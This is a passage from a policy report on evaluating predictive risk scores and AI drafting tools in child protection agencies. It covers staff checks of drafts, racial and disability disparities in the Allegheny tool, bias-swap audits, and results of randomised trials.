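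The links in a drafted note should lead to the audio as well as the transcript. If a mother says "I don't leave them at weekends" and the transcript omits the "don't", a false sentence in the note will match the transcript. The agency also has to keep the audio until the worker has finished checking, and test whether the links lead to the right place.

Links from the note to the recording don't help caseworkers find omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. Software could also highlight the parts of the conversation that no sentence in the note draws on. Most of these would be small talk, but they would include the part about the neighbour.

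### Logging edits and planting errors

A log that keeps the first draft beside the approved note lets the agency see what staff change. If workers in every team keep deleting the same kind of assumption, the agency can ask the supplier to fix the prompt. The log can also record how long each draft was open, which helps the agency spot notes that were approved too quickly to have been read properly, such as a 900-word note open for only 40 seconds.

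The number of edits does not measure the accuracy of the drafts. If staff correct 700 serious errors one year and 350 the next, either the software has improved or staff are catching a smaller share of the errors. Managers should also avoid ranking staff by the time they spend on drafts, because staff can leave a draft open without reading it.

Planted errors can help distinguish between the two explanations. The software changes a correct draft in a known way, for instance by attributing the boy's words to his mother or leaving out the neighbour, and records whether the investigator corrects the error. The test should use notes of her own visits, because she relies on her memory of them in real work. Staff need to know that these tests happen, but not when. The software must restore the correct text before anyone can save the note, so that nobody else reads the planted error.

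The test needs enough errors to give a useful estimate. If staff catch 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 56 to 81 per cent. At those rates, if there were 1,000 serious errors a year, between about 190 and 440 would stay in the record. The agency should report omissions separately and treat the result as optimistic, because people who expect a test read more carefully.

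The same test can show how long a check should take. An agency could randomly assign drafts to a five-minute or a 20-minute check, and have some investigators write down their own view before they read the draft. If investigators catch far more omissions in 20 minutes than in five, managers should set aside 20 minutes for every visit before they count any time as saved.

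## Testing for racial and other disparities

An overall catch rate of 70 per cent could mean 80 per cent for one group of families and 50 per cent for another. Before an agency tests a score or a draft for such differences, it has to choose which kind of difference to measure, because people use "disparity" to mean at least four different things.

### Four kinds of gap

A gap in scores is a difference in the tool's output, such as the share of each group that scores 18 or more. A gap in decisions is a difference in what staff do, such as the share of referrals they investigate. A gap in errors is a difference in mistakes, such as the share of children in danger whom the agency misses in each group. A gap in outcomes is a difference in what happens to the children afterwards, such as removal or injury.

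Suppose an agency takes 1,000 referrals from each of two groups. In group A, 100 children are in danger, and in group B, 50 are. For simplicity, assume that investigators recognise danger whenever they visit and that the agency then removes the child.

| | A before | B before | Gap in points | A with tool | B with tool | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 18 or more | – | – | – | 30% | 20% | 10 |
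| Referrals investigated | 50% | 40% | 10 | 46% | 42% | 4 |
| Children in danger missed | 30% | 30% | 0 | 28% | 10% | 18 |
| Removals | 7.0% | 3.5% | 3.5 | 7.2% | 4.5% | 2.7 |

The tool narrows the gap in investigations from 10 points to 4 but creates an 18-point gap in missed children. The agency now misses fewer children in both groups. Both supporters and critics of the tool could therefore cite accurate figures from this table.

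An agency usually can't eliminate every disparity at once. Suppose a tool flags 200 children in one group and 100 in another, and 30 per cent of the flagged children in each group later enter care. A flag then indicates the same likelihood of entering care in both groups, but the tool wrongly flags 140 children in the first and 70 in the second. Unless the tool became more accurate, the agency could even out those errors only if a flag indicated a different likelihood in each group.

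### Rival figures from Allegheny

Before the AFST existed, Allegheny's screeners investigated referrals about Black children more often than those about White children. The published studies differ on whether the tool changed this disparity.

The most favourable figure comes from a 2023 working paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who estimated that the racial gap in investigations fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8 among referrals scoring 19 or 20. In the 2026 journal version, they widened the top band to 18–20 and left out referrals from October 2019 onwards to keep the pandemic from distorting the follow-up. They estimated a fall from 9.2 points to 3.2, and this is the figure to quote.

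The GroupLens study, led by Hao-Fei Cheng and Logan Stapleton, compared the screeners with a hypothetical county where the tool alone decides, opening an investigation for every child who scores 15 or more and for no one else. In the first results, the gap was 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for the screeners who used it.

In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that the study had used the wrong files, in which an identifier sometimes confused one child with another, and sent them new data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the whole analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The number of records from after the tool's launch dropped from 51,750 to 35,697, but the main result held, with a racial gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for the screeners. A secondary result reversed, with the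 tool alone appearing 2 points less accurate than the screeners instead of 4.5 points more accurate.

The follow-up to the study of the AFST's software fault, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found the same 9-point gap before and after the launch.

| Study | What it counts | Period | Gap before | Gap after | Gap for tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupLens, first data | Children | 2015 to mid-2018 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 20.0 |
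| Stapleton and colleagues, new data | Children | 2015 to mid-2018 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Referrals | 2015 to 2017 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, all referrals | Referrals | 2010 to September 2019 | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not estimated |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, scores 18–20 | Referrals | 2013 to September 2019 | 9.2 | 3.2 | Not estimated |

### Why the answers differ

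Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare screeners who have the tool with screeners who had none, the comparison a county needs when deciding whether to adopt it. They call the GroupLens comparison, in which the tool decides alone, "purely theoretical", since the county never meant to use it that way. That is true, but an agency that later cuts its screening staff to save money moves closer to letting the tool decide alone. Both findings can be right, because a tool can be more unequal than the people using it and still make their decisions more equal than before.

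The cut-off of 15 makes the tool look somewhat worse than it needs to. GroupLens chose it partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as the screeners ordered, but in the corrected data, using the tool alone would lead to investigations of about 59 per cent of the Black and White children, compared with about 47 per cent under the screeners. The result does not depend on this choice, however. De-Arteaga and colleagues kept the number of investigations the same and still found a gap of 15 points for the tool alone. If the county had investigated only the children in the mandatory group, the gap in the corrected data would have been 11.7 points, still more than the screeners' 7.1.

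The before-and-after results are harder to reconcile. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap fell by 3.3 points, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change and the analysis of the corrected data found very little. One reason is that Rittenhouse and colleagues' "before" period starts in 2010, while the other two studies start in 2015. In the Rittenhouse data, the overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then partly grew back, so the result depends on which years a study covers. The gap among the highest-scoring referrals also fell, and it stayed lower.

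Measured disparities also depend on how a study counts families and defines racial groups. A family with four children counts four times in the GroupLens data and once in the other two studies. GroupLens treats a child as White only if the county recorded no other race. Rittenhouse and colleagues classify a referral as White if it includes a White child and no Black child, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compare Black children with everyone else.

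The fault study's "no change" result is also weaker evidence than it seems. The estimated general change in the racial gap was close to zero, but given the margin of error, the odds of investigation for Black children, relative to others, could have fallen by more than a third or risen by almost half. For referrals that qualified for the mandatory flag, the estimate suggested a smaller gap, as in Rittenhouse and colleagues' results, but it was too imprecise to count as a finding.

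Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the default to investigate for much of the improvement, because the gap shrank most among the referrals it covers. That explanation is doubtful for the first 17 months, when the software fault hid most of the mandatory flags and staff investigated the qualifying referrals at about the same rate anyway. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, but De-Arteaga and colleagues' counts contradict this. The new division of labour between screeners and supervisors may also have helped narrow the gap. The tool probably contributed to the narrowing for high-scoring families, but the evidence that the default did so is weak.

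In another county's randomised trial, *Better Together?* found smaller racial gaps among children with low scores, so the range of scores in which the gaps change may differ by county.

### Fewer errors in both groups

The gap among high-scoring families narrowed largely because the county investigated more White families. A parent who thinks the county investigates too many families will not count that as progress. Whether the change helped children depends on the errors, which Rittenhouse and colleagues also compare by race. The percentages in this table are shares of all referrals in each group.

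| | Black, before → after | White, before → after | Gap in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a removal within six months | 3.02 → 2.70 | 1.50 → 1.17 | 1.52 → 1.53 |
| Investigated, no removal within six months | 42.8 → 41.2 | 37.0 → 35.6 | 5.8 → 5.6 |
| Investigated, no allegation substantiated | 24.8 → 20.2 | 21.7 → 17.8 | 3.1 → 2.4 |

Every rate fell for both groups, and Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that decisions improved for both. The absolute gap in missed removals did not change, but the ratio to the White rate grew from about 2 to 2.3. An evaluation commissioned by the county had similar findings. According to GroupLens's summary, the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations and may have widened the gap in accuracy.

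The fall in missed removals is also weaker evidence than it looks, because removals were rarer in 2015–19 than over the decade as a whole, and a county that removes fewer children will also record fewer "missed" removals. The researchers could check the trend in unnecessary investigations against abuse reports that the county must investigate by law, where these errors rose. They could not do this for missed removals, because the county never screens those reports out.

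The researchers tried to separate fair differences from unfair ones by comparing Black and White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The gap between these children fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. But the researchers define potential for maltreatment as removal within six months if the child stays at home, so the method assumes that removals are fair. The racial gap in removals within three months also fell, by 1.7 points from about 3.5, though this estimate passes only the loosest conventional test of significance. Two of the three researchers built the tool and have an interest in a company that sells data analysis, which is a reason for others to repeat the work.

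The fault study is the only one of these to look at poverty. Before the tool's launch, staff investigated 66 per cent of referrals from neighbourhoods with high poverty and 61 per cent of the rest. Afterwards they investigated 58 and 57 per cent, while the tool alone would have produced rates of 65 and 54 per cent. The raw gap in staff decisions nearly disappeared, but after adjusting for the mix of cases, the researchers could not attribute that change to the tool.

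### An audit of the design choices

All of these studies take the tool's design as given, but the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) examined the design. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) starts from a footnote in which the AFST's builders called the threshold for including a fact in the model "rather arbitrary". The auditors regard that threshold as a policy decision that nobody voted on, because it could have determined whether the model counted a parent's mental health diagnosis.

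The county gave the auditors its training data, with about 800 variables, and the weights of the model in use in July 2021. Their clearest example is the rule that the screen shows one score or label for the whole family, based on its highest-scoring child. In their illustration, a caller reports concerns about a five-year-old who scores 5. The child's siblings, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18, so the screen shows the family as high-risk. Under this rule, 33 per cent of Black households are "high risk", compared with 20 per cent of other households.

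Family size probably explains part of this. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that referrals about Black children tend to involve more children. If each child had a separate 10 per cent chance of scoring 18 or more, a family with four children would have a 34 per cent chance of getting the label. The real effect is smaller because siblings share most of their records. The reason for the rule is that county staff must assess every child on a referral, and a teenager in danger needs attention even if the call was about someone else. Showing one score per child would serve that purpose without basing the five-year-old's score on a teenager's history.

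The auditors also object to scoring families on facts they can never change. An old jail record or diagnosis can keep raising a parent's score however well the parent is doing now, and the parent has no way to contest it. A builder would answer that old records help predict removal. An agency could test how much they help by rebuilding the model without records older than, say, five years, and publishing how accuracy and each gap between groups change.

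The title of HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) overstates the audit's findings. The auditors wrote that their measures were not meant to show whether the tool was fair, because they doubt that anyone can judge errors in a model that predicts the agency's own actions. They asked Allegheny County for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication. The evaluation section of the county Department of Human Services' web page about the tool lists only reviews that the department commissioned. The county corrected the GroupLens data within days, and a public reply of that quality to the audit would have been useful.

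### Parents with disabilities

In October 2022, Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, complained to the US Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. The complaint raised concerns about how the AFST assesses a family's risk, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). WESA (2023), the local public radio station, reported that federal civil rights lawyers had been considering the tool's possible effects on disabled people, though this scrutiny was not a finding against the county.

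The score can't have directly affected any decision about the daughter's return, because caseworkers never see it. If the tool harmed this father, it did so earlier by making an investigation more likely. A disability could raise a score through the records it leaves. The first version of the AFST used parents' histories with public mental health services, and the county has no such record of a parent who pays a private therapist for the same condition. The builders later removed most of the mental health fields, but other traces of a disability can remain, such as earlier referrals from worried professionals.

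Researchers can compare racial groups because race appears in the county's data, but disability usually appears only when somebody has used a service. A comparison of "disabled" and "other" parents may therefore be a comparison of people who use public services with everybody else. An agency could ask a sample of parents whether they have a disability, with their consent and outside any investigation. It could then take the parents whose children never entered care, divide them into those with and without a disability, and compare the percentage flagged in each group.

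### Risk scores made from case notes

When a language model turns notes into a score, the disparity between groups depends on how the agency uses that score. In their Toronto study, Moon and colleagues argue that a more precise ranking can widen the difference between groups when help is scarce. In their model, two groups differ in average risk by Δ, and an agency selects everyone who scores above a cut-off t. The term ρ measures how closely scores follow risk, from 0 (pure noise) to 1. For strict cut-offs, the logarithm of the ratio between the groups' chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to t × ρ × Δ.

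The table shows this for two groups whose average risk differs by half a standard deviation. Each cell gives the share selected from the higher-risk group, then from the lower-risk group.

| | Looser cut-off (t = 1) | Stricter cut-off (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy ranking (ρ = 0.5) | 22.7% and 15.9%, ratio 1.4 | 4.0% and 2.3%, ratio 1.8 |
| Precise ranking (ρ = 1) | 30.9% and 15.9%, ratio 1.9 | 6.7% and 2.3%, ratio 2.9 |

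Noisy scores give people in the lower-scoring group a better relative chance of selection than precise scores do. Moon and colleagues found the same pattern when they added noise to the scores of families in inner and outer Toronto. They compared areas, so their study does not show a racial disparity.

An agency can't tell from the pattern alone whether anything is wrong. With the precise ranking, the stricter cut-off raises the ratio from 1.9 to 2.9 but narrows the gap from 15 points to about 4. If selection means a place in a support programme and the higher-scoring group really needs it more, the ratio is what the agency wanted. But the same ratio is a reason to stop if selection means an investigation, or if the scores are high because one area's caseworkers write more negative notes.

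### Changing one detail at a time

An agency can test for disparities by giving the software the same notes twice with one detail changed. Drafts have no scores to compare across groups, and real families differ in too many ways for a raw comparison of their notes to show much. The agency should use closed cases or invented visits, on a system cleared to hold such data.

| Detail | How to make the second copy | What can go wrong |
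|---|---|---|
| Name | Change only the name, using several names for each group | A name can also suggest age or class |
| Gender | Change names, pronouns and words such as "mother" | Some facts, such as a pregnancy, fit only one version, so leave those notes out |
| Race | Change the stated race | Race may matter to the facts, as when a child reports racist abuse |
| Disability | Replace the disability with a condition that has no bearing on care, such as hay fever | A disability can properly change what support a parent needs |
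| Dialect | Ask a speaker of the dialect to rewrite the quoted speech without changing any facts | A language model asked to do the rewriting may change the facts too |

The agency runs both copies through the software with identical settings. Somebody then replaces names and pronouns in the drafts with neutral ones, so that the auditors can't tell which version they are reading and their assumptions don't affect the result. For disability, where the content of the draft may reveal the version, the agency should write down in advance which differences it would accept. It can accept an offer of easy-read letters, for example, but not a lower opinion of the parent's honesty.

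Auditors compare which facts each draft keeps, how it is worded and what action it recommends. Here is an invented result for the family whose children are alone at night, with the mother changed to a father in one copy.

| | Copy with a father | Copy with a mother |
|---|---|---|
| Facts kept | "A neighbour looks in at about 11." | No mention of the neighbour |
| Wording | "Father works two night shifts to support the family." | "Mother leaves the children alone to work nights." |
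| Recommended action | "Refer for help with night-time childcare." | "Consider a written safety plan." |

One pair like this proves nothing, because two runs on identical notes can differ as much. Suppose the agency tests 200 pairs in which only the name changes, from one common among White families to one common among Black families. In 176 pairs, both drafts suggest a safety plan or neither does. In 18 pairs, only the draft with the Black family's name suggests one, and in six, only the other draft does. If the name made no difference, those 24 pairs would split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 6, in either direction, would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. The name therefore probably matters. Across the 200 pairs, the drafts with the Black family's name suggest 12 more safety plans than the others.

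An agency that tests five details on 20 measures makes 100 comparisons, and about five will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if the software treats families equally. It should choose two or three main measures before it starts, such as the share of protective facts kept and the share of drafts that recommend a safety plan, and use a second test to check any differences it finds on the others. It also has to check whether each draft is accurate, because the software could treat two families equally by leaving the neighbour out of both drafts.

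The Allegheny dispute suggests measuring bias in three sets of notes from the same visits: the software's unedited drafts, the drafts after workers have corrected them, and notes that workers write without the software. Screeners made the AFST's decisions less unequal, and caseworkers may do the same to drafts, or they may correct the draft about the father more carefully than the one about the mother. Without the third set, the agency could tell that a draft was biased but not whether the software had made its records worse.

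### Accents, dialects and recordings

If the software starts from audio, a test that only changes words in the written text will miss any bias introduced by speech recognition. Speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with ways of speaking that were rare in the recordings it was trained on. The more often it gets a family's words wrong, the more chances there are for it to drop a "not" and reverse the meaning of what they said.

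To test this, an agency can write scripts based on typical visits and pay people with different accents to perform them in the same room with the same phone. The performers should include people who speak English as a second language and people whose disability affects their speech. Auditors then count wrong words and wrong facts separately. Actors reading a script speak more clearly than a tired parent with a television on, so the agency should also audit real recordings, with permission, and expect higher error rates.

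A summary can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. In African American English, "she be working nights" means that she regularly works nights, so a draft that says "she is working tonight" reports a routine as a single event. In Scotland, a mother who was "out for the messages" was buying groceries. A reviewer who doesn't speak the dialect may miss such mistakes, so the auditors need to include people who do.

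### Bias that the swap leaves in place

Changing the name in a case file to test for racial bias can miss bias in the investigator's own wording. Suppose an investigator writes that a Black father was "aggressive" and that a White father who behaved the same way was "upset". If testers copy the Black father's notes and change only the name, both copies still contain "aggressive". Software that summarises both faithfully will produce matching drafts, so the test will find no bias, even though the judge will still read that the Black father was aggressive.

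A test that compares two copies of a family's notes, changing only the name, can miss unfairness in the family's recorded history. If neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily, a summary that lists six earlier referrals can be accurate and unaffected by the name, but still unfair. Both copies also contain other clues to race or class, such as a street, a school or a church. If the model responds to those clues in both copies, the test will miss it. A separate test can swap the street and the school as well.

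An agency that has recordings of visits can check investigators' notes for bias. It can give auditors transcripts of visits to Black and White families, with names removed, and ask them to describe each parent's behaviour before they see what the investigator wrote. If investigators use words like "aggressive" or "failed to engage" more often for Black parents than for White parents whom the auditors describe in the same terms, the bias was in the notes before the software processed them. Transcripts don't capture tone of voice, so auditors will need to listen to the audio of disputed passages, and they may then guess the speaker's race and apply their own assumptions.

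## Measuring effects on children and families

An agency could know that its tool ranks referrals well and treats similar families alike without knowing whether the tool has made any child safer. A score or a draft affects a child only through what staff do next and what help is available. Suppose the teacher's referral scores 19 and the agency investigates. The investigator and the mother agree that she needs night-time childcare, but the only local scheme has a four-month waiting list, so the children are still alone at night even though the prediction may have been right.

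An invented example shows how the benefit shrinks at each step from screening to services. Among 1,000 referrals, a tool leads staff to investigate 30 families they would have screened out, and to screen out 30 they would have investigated. Ten of the newly investigated families have a child in danger. The agency can offer six of them a service, which helps three. One of the families it no longer visits would have benefited from a visit, so the net gain is two families in 1,000. A more accurate model might find twelve families with a child in danger instead of ten, but it would not shorten the waiting list for services.

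To measure that gain, researchers have to compare families in cases where staff used the tool with similar families in cases where they didn't. Three randomised trials of risk scores have done this, two in Colorado and one in Pennsylvania.

### A Colorado trial with hospital records

*Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about six social workers decided which referrals to investigate. The software showed them a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal within two years for a random half of families, and hid it for the rest. Families that were reported again were meant to stay in their original group. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

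The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records and counted visits starting 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. Their main measure, a "harm index", combines six counts, including urgent visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits and diagnosed maltreatment. In the table, the p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. The last two are approximate, calculated from the published margins of error.

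| Outcome | Effect of access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions | 21 per cent lower | 0.068 |
| Child in the worst 1 per cent of the index | About 60 per cent less likely | 0.004 |
| Any further referral | 1.8 points lower | 0.4 |
| Any removal | 0.3 points higher | 0.7 |

The abstract from January 2025 reports a 29 per cent fall in injuries, which matches a table covering only 3,431 of the children. The estimate for the full sample is a 21 per cent fall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 44 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. An agency should plan on a fall smaller than 21 per cent. A trial of this size can detect only large effects, so estimates that are statistically significant, or nearly so, tend to be too big.

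The most striking result is based on only about 47 children, the worst 1 per cent of 4,681. The published figures imply that roughly 31 of them were in the group without scores and 16 in the group with scores. The researchers had registered the separate hospital outcomes in advance, but not this measure or the method of combining the outcomes into an index. Most other ways of combining the outcomes give similar results, but counting each hospital visit only once gives a p-value of 0.10.

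The randomisation also had errors. A software fault overwrote the group assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded, and the repair later moved 80 others from the group without scores to the group with scores. The p-value for the harm index rises to 0.10 if none of the children who switched had any relevant hospital visits, and the effect nearly triples if they all had very many. The errors therefore don't account for the result, but they matter because the main finding is so close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

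Vaithianathan's team built the tool, and the trial was part of a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. Grimon and Mills work at other universities, and a Princeton University centre funded the project.

### How could a score help if staff did not follow it?

An early draft of the study reported the odd result that staff who could see the score seemed to investigate fewer high-scoring families than staff who could not. The current version traces this to 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow group that never opened the tool. Leaving them out is reasonable, since a score that nobody saw can't have changed a decision, though the researchers did so after seeing the result.

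Excluding those children, the score made almost no difference to how often staff investigated families at any level of risk. The county investigated about 30 per cent of children in each group, and high-scoring children were no more likely to get a visit than low-scoring ones. If children did better, staff must have chosen different families to investigate at every level of the score.

There is some direct evidence that risk scores helped staff decide which children to investigate. Among the children staff screened out, those screened with the score available later suffered less harm than those screened without it. The agency investigated neither group, so staff with the score were probably better at recognising which children they could safely leave alone. Among the children the agency did investigate, investigators found an injury in about 11 per cent of cases when staff had the score,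 compared with 6 per cent when they did not.

The researchers think the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation, which the model did not use. Meeting notes give this explanation modest support. With the score available, 63 per cent of notes mentioned siblings or custody, up from 59 per cent, and 69 per cent used words about timing such as "prior" or "new", up from 65 per cent. Almost all of the benefit came from referrals where the notes recorded some uncertainty. That fits one of the decisions that changed in Douglas County, where a high score led a team to reconsider an allegation that lacked important details. But the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded staff to look at the family's past.

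The explanation also depends on investigations protecting children. Randomisation meant that children in the two groups were, on average, in equal danger at the start, so a team that left safer children alone must have sent investigators to children in more danger. Total harm could fall only if those visits, or the services that followed, helped. That is plausible, but few other studies have measured how child protection work affects injuries. In a county where investigations lead to no useful action, the same improvement in choosing families might not help anyone.

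These results are evidence against requiring staff to follow the score. Among screened-out children who scored 20, harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff could not see the score and only 0.1 above when they could. The researchers conclude that a rule requiring an investigation at high scores would have added little.

The trial's findings on race are less certain than those on injuries. Only 170 of the children were Black. Low-scoring Black children were much less likely to be investigated when staff could see the score, but some comparison groups contained as few as 23 children. The change was not statistically significant in the version of the analysis that the researchers registered in advance.

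*Better Together?* also estimates that the tool paid for itself. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, against public savings of $1.25 million if it prevented 20 cases of maltreatment at $62,500 each. The figure of 20 comes from the worst 1 per cent of the harm index, so the savings depend on those few dozen children and on counting each avoided case of extreme harm as a prevented case of maltreatment.

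### The trials in Northampton and Douglas Counties

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and in some cases they saw a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

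Fewer later referrals could mean that children were safer, but they could also result partly from placing children outside the home, because a teacher has less reason to report a mother whose child no longer lives with her. To separate the two effects, an agency could compare referrals per month that children spent at home, though the children who stay at home are a different and probably safer group. Injuries treated in hospital would be a better check because researchers can count them wherever the child lives.

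Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman found much smaller effects in Douglas County, Colorado, where they randomised access to the score. In their summary of the trial, Eiermann and colleagues, a team that includes all three, say staff with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but did not change their treatment of low-risk cases in the same way. They describe the overall impact as unexpectedly modest and attribute this to staff disregarding scores they disagreed with.

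The Douglas County trial also had less chance of detecting effects on children. It assigned access to the scores by team and day, so a family reported again might land in the other group. After three reports, a family would have only a one-in-eight chance of having had a team that couldn't see its score every time. That design works for studying a single decision, but the two groups become more alike over months. The larger Colorado trial avoided this by keeping each family in one group.

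The trials also tested different decisions. The Colorado teams chose whom to investigate, while Northampton's supervisors chose which cases to look at more closely, so a county can't average the results to predict its own. Results from studies without randomisation vary as well. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research on 121 American counties that found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments, and another study in which the effect on low-income families differed between counties in the same state.

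### Before and after in Allegheny County

Allegheny County never randomised the use of its tool. It contracted Stanford University to evaluate the tool's effects, and the county's Department of Human Services says foundations helped pay for both the tool and the evaluation. The Stanford researchers compared families before and after the launch. This comparison can show whether something changed and by how much, but crediting the tool requires assuming that nothing else important changed at the same time.

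Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children from the 19 months before the tool's launch with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. By that measure, accuracy rose, but part of the gain faded, and it faded faster for Black children. Decisions to screen out may have become slightly less accurate. The share of children the county investigated had been falling before the launch but stopped falling afterward.

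One purpose of the tool was to make decisions more consistent across screeners. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among the 11 screeners who handled many referrals in both periods.

The county changed other rules when it launched the tool. Screeners had been required to arrange a home assessment for many families with a child under seven, and the county lowered that age limit to four. The software fault that showed staff wrong scores also lasted for most of the "after" period. The evaluation therefore measured the combined effect of new rules, a new division of labour and a partly broken tool. Its measure of accuracy has a separate problem, because it relies on "further action", which the county itself decides.

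The second evaluation followed outcomes for longer, but its study period included the COVID-19 pandemic. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared the same earlier period with October 2019 to March 2021, when screeners used a later version of the model. It also tracked abuse reports that the county must investigate by law, whatever the score. A change caused by the pandemic or a new policy should appear in these reports as well as in those screened with the score. The table shows how outcomes within 180 days changed.

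| Within 180 days | After an investigation that screeners chose | After an investigation required by law |
|---|---|---|
| Another report | 1.2 points lower | No significant change |
| Another report that led to an investigation | 3.8 points higher | Nearly the same rise |
| Another report that led to services | 2.8 points higher | No significant change |
| Removal | 2.7 points lower | 1.5 points lower |

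The right-hand column makes the evaluation much more useful because it shows that more than half of the fall in removals also occurred where the tool had no role. That leaves about 1.2 points that the tool might explain, assuming the pandemic affected both kinds of case equally. It may not have, because closed schools probably cut reports of hunger and missed lessons more than reports of serious violence.

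Screeners investigated more high-scoring children than before, but the share of investigations that led to services fell by 8 percentage points. That share should have risen if the county had simply become better at finding families who needed help. It also fell for legally required investigations, so a change in policy may be responsible. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they can't fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policies that came with it. The two evaluations are good evidence that the launch did no obvious harm, but they only weakly support the claim that the score itself made children safer.

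### Do more removals count as a benefit?

The 2023 Stanford evaluation lists fewer removals as one of the improvements it looked for. Baron and colleagues, studying Northampton, treat more placements among the highest-risk children as a sign of better targeting. Both interpretations can be sensible, but a tool has not been tested if it would be judged a success whether removals rose or fell.

Those who count more removals as a benefit argue that agencies remove children in response to grave danger. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the event its model predicts as a safety problem so significant that a judge orders the child out of the home. If an agency has been overlooking such children, they say, a tool that finds them will rightly increase removals. The Northampton results fit this view, because placements rose at the top of the risk scale and later referrals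 fell.

The opposing view is that removal itself seriously harms a child, and that a rise in removals shows only that the agency used its power more. A supervisor who sees a score of 20 may look harder at that family than at others and find grounds for removal that they might have found in any poor household. Staff may also fear blame for leaving a high-scoring child at home. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that this fear could explain the extra investigations in Douglas County. A score that prompts removals will also look more accurate, because most of these models predict removal.

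The number of removals alone can't show which of these answers is right. An agency should treat each removal as a harm that needs justifying, and look for the justification in events it does not control. If removals rise and injuries fall, including among children who stayed at home, the case for the tool is fairly strong. If removals rise while injuries stay level, or if judges send many of the children home within weeks, the tool has probably led to unnecessary removals. The Colorado trial found less harm without a clear change in removals, though its margin of error includes a possible rise of 1.7 percentage points from a base of 3.5 per cent. An agency should write down which reading it prefers before the results come in.

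### What evaluations of drafting tools have measured

Evaluations of language-model systems have mostly measured time and staff satisfaction. Swindon's pilot and the Turing evaluation took place in adult social care, and Justice Transcribe serves the probation service, so none of them could have shown an effect on children. Coram timed the write-up of supervision meetings. The Toronto researchers tested their model on closed cases, so its answers could not affect a family. These studies do not show whether drafting tools make children safer, less safe or make no difference.

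The trials of risk scores can't fill that gap. The Colorado score gave staff a summary of the past, and they read the allegation themselves. A drafting tool works on the new information in the allegation, which the score seems to have given staff more time to consider. Eiermann and colleagues suggest future research on tools that analyse descriptions of the allegation.

A drafting tool could help children by giving an investigator time for another visit or by recording a detail that she would have forgotten. It could also harm them, for instance if a supervisor relies on a draft's incorrect statement that an aunt will stay overnight and closes the case. Both effects could occur in the same agency, and an average saving of ten minutes a visit would not show which was larger.

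### A staggered trial

Most agencies introduce software team by team anyway. If they choose the order by lottery, the rollout becomes a trial at little extra cost. Here is a possible schedule for 20 teams.

| Teams | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Typing | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| 6–10 | Typing | Typing | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| 11–15 | Typing | Typing | Typing | Tool | Tool |
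| 16–20 | Typing | Typing | Typing | Typing | Tool |

In the third quarter, ten teams have the tool and ten do not, so a school holiday or a new policy affects both groups. Allegheny's evaluations lacked this protection. The agency should leave each team's first month with the tool out of the main analysis, because staff are still learning to use it, and the contract should bar the supplier from changing the model during the evaluation.

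Randomising whole teams limits spillover, the tool's effect on families in the comparison group. Without it, an investigator who uses the software for one family may later write notes on a comparison family under the same headings. In Colorado, the same teams handled families with and without scores on the same morning. The researchers found no sign that teams decided differently about the other families on days when they saw many scores, but their test could not detect a habit staff picked up over months.

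Some spillover will happen even between teams. If a family moves to another team, a worker without the tool may rely on a history that the software drafted. The agency should analyse each family according to the team that first had its case, as the Colorado researchers did with their original groups. It should also ask the teams without the tool whether they use ChatGPT, as many social workers already do.

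The main outcomes should include some that matter to parents as well as to managers:

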